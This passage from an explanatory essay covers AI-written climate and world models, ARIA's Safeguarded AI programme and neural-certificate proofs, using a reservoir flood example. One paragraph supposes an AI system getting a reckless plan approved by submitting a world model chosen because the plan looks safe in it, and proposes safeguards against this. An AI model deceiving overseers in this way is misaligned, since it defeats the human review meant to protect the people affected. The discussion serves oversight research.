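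A good new rule for clouds can make a climate model worse if the model's other rules were tuned to compensate for the old cloud rule's errors. *Reduced Cloud Cover Errors in a Hybrid AI-Climate Model Through Equation Discovery* (2025) combined equation discovery with automatic tuning in the German climate model ICON-A. According to *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026), the approach works if modellers recalibrate the new rule together with the existing ones.

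Equation discovery also complicates the use of Sutton's bitter lesson against explicit models. Symbolic regression is a general search method that can use more computing power, as Sutton recommends, but it produces an explicit formula. People still supplied the candidate quantities and physical rules, and chose the final formula. That formula also covers only one process in one grid box. Nobody has found a short equation for the whole atmosphere this way, and there may not be one.

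### Language models as authors of weather code

Language models can write a whole program instead of a single formula. *Machine learning is revolutionizing weather forecasting* (2026) describes them as becoming the main developers of code. It recommends dividing large models of the Earth into smaller packages with clear interfaces, so that an AI agent can find, test and change one part without needing to understand the rest. This would also help human auditors.

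According to Kochkov and colleagues, NOAA's atmospheric model FV3 has 376,578 lines of code and GraphCast has 5,417. At 100 lines an hour, checking FV3's code would take one person about two working years, and checking GraphCast's would take less than two weeks. But what GraphCast has learned about weather is in its weights, so checking its code would not reveal it.

A newer question is whether language models can improve the physics as well as the code. *Can LLM Agents Improve Imperfect Earth System Model Parameterizations?* (2026) examines this question and how ten language models typically fail when they try. Claude Code generated code for the study under human oversight. There is much less evidence on accuracy for this approach than for NeuralGCM or nudging, which forecasters have tested on hundreds of days of weather.

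### World models that AI writes and people audit

The corresponding reply for guaranteed safe AI is that language models could write the world model as a *probabilistic program*, and people could audit it. A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that draws some of its values at random. Running it many times shows how often each outcome occurs. For the dam above the town, part of it might be

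rain = a random draw from the forecast

inflow = 0.4 × rain × area of the hills

new volume = old volume + inflow − release

A hydrologist who reads this can object to the 0.4, the share of the rain that reaches the reservoir. Suppose 80 mm of rain falls on 1,000 km² of hills, which is 80 million cubic metres of water. With a share of 0.4, 32 million flows in. If the reservoir holds 80 million and the operator releases 30 million, it ends up with 82 million, below its capacity of 100 million. But if the ground is already soaked, the share might be 0.8. Then 64 million flows in, and with the same release the total reaches 114 million and the dam overflows.

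Tests on past storms might miss this fault if few of those storms fell on soaked ground. A network trained on the same storms could have the same fault, but the hydrologist would have no line of code to object to. If experts audited it fully, the program would reach Level 3 in the six-level ranking by Dalrymple and colleagues.

Such a model may predict less accurately than a network, as the cloud formula did. For a verifier, lower accuracy affects convenience more than safety, as long as people know how large the errors can be. For example, a reservoir operator might keep enough room for three times the typical error in the inflow forecast. If that error is 5 million cubic metres with a network and 10 million with the readable program, the operator must keep 30 million free instead of 15 million. The town then stores less water but has the same protection from floods.

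Using AI to write explicit models also changes one of the sceptic's premises. The IFS took decades of expert work, which few fields could match. If a language model can draft a plausible model of a reservoir or a supply chain in an hour, readable models become possible in many more fields. They still need rules that somebody knows or data from which to infer them, so the dispute over how much a world model must predict remains.

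Auditing then becomes the slow part, because AI can write code far faster than people can read it. There is a second danger if the system that writes the world model also proposes the plan. There may be 50 plausible models of a river, and a reckless plan will look safe in a few of them. An AI system trying to get its plan approved could submit one of those, with every line defensible on its own. Having a separate system write the model would help, as would finalizing the model before anyone sees the plan.

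### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme changes direction

The largest public attempt to build tools for this approach is ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, which has £59 million and runs until the end of 2027. The original plan was to build a language and software for formal models, train specialised AI systems to use them, and demonstrate the result on physical systems such as power grids. ARIA has since dropped the training of specialised AI systems and changed the demonstration. It gives reasons other than a retreat from modelling the physical world, though a sceptic might read the changes that way.

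In November 2025, ARIA cancelled £18 million in funding for a team that would have developed the specialised AI. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple, then the programme's director, says that every leading model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. General-purpose models would probably soon have many of the skills that the specialised ones were meant to learn, so funding the specialised ones separately made less sense. ARIA moved the money to the modelling and proof tools.

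ARIA then changed the demonstrations, dropping a planned second round of funding for physical applications and making cybersecurity the main focus, though it let existing projects finish. The original demonstrations were meant to show that companies could offer powerful AI through a checked channel with much less risk than through a general chatbot. ARIA explains on its programme page that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that "high-risk dual-use AI might not be made openly available". If anyone can get such AI, a checked channel protects people less, and they need systems that can withstand attack.

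Dalrymple gave two further reasons in the interview. The first was that society may have less time before AI changes it greatly, and work on software produces results sooner than work on physical systems. The second was that AI systems will soon carry out long research projects by themselves, and people will need tools to oversee them. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

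Nora Ammann has since taken over as director, with Dalrymple as technical adviser. In her programme thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that the programme changed direction because AI progressed faster than expected and because a timely international agreement to release powerful AI only through verified gatekeepers became less likely. The programme therefore aims to make society more resilient. She doesn't mention the success of learned weather models as a reason.

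Cybersecurity comes first in the new thesis, but formal modelling of physical systems remains part of it. The modelling language must be able to combine differential equations, probabilities, sets of possibilities with no probabilities assigned, and neural networks. As the tools mature, Ammann wants to apply them to areas such as energy, transport and medical devices. A longer list of possible applications includes water systems and weather prediction.

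For scientific models such as climate models, Ammann suggests that the verifier may have to check consistency instead of correctness. For a weather model, this could mean proving that its parts use the same figure for the water passing between them, without proving that its forecasts are right. This aim is more modest than the original guarantee, but it better suits a system that nobody can describe exactly.

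The thesis also gives learning a role in the proof itself, through *neural certificates*. Suppose an AI system controls the dam by some rule, and x describes the state of the reservoir and the river. To prove that the town never floods, it is enough to find a function V with these properties:

- V(x) ≤ 1 in the starting state
- V(x) > 1 in every state in which the town is flooded
- V(x′) ≤ V(x) whenever the world model allows x′ to follow x

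V starts at or below 1 and can never rise, so the system can never reach a flooded state. The energy of a weight on a spring works the same way. For a complicated system, nobody may be able to write V by hand, but developers can train a network to represent it and use a small, trusted program to check the three conditions. Ammann expects checking V to take far less work than finding it.

Nobody has to understand this network, because a wrong V fails the check and can't produce a false guarantee. No such check catches a wrong world model. The program can confirm that V never rises under the river's equations as written, but it can't confirm that 0.4 is the right share of the rain. Checking that number still takes measurements, or a hydrologist who knows how soaked ground behaves.
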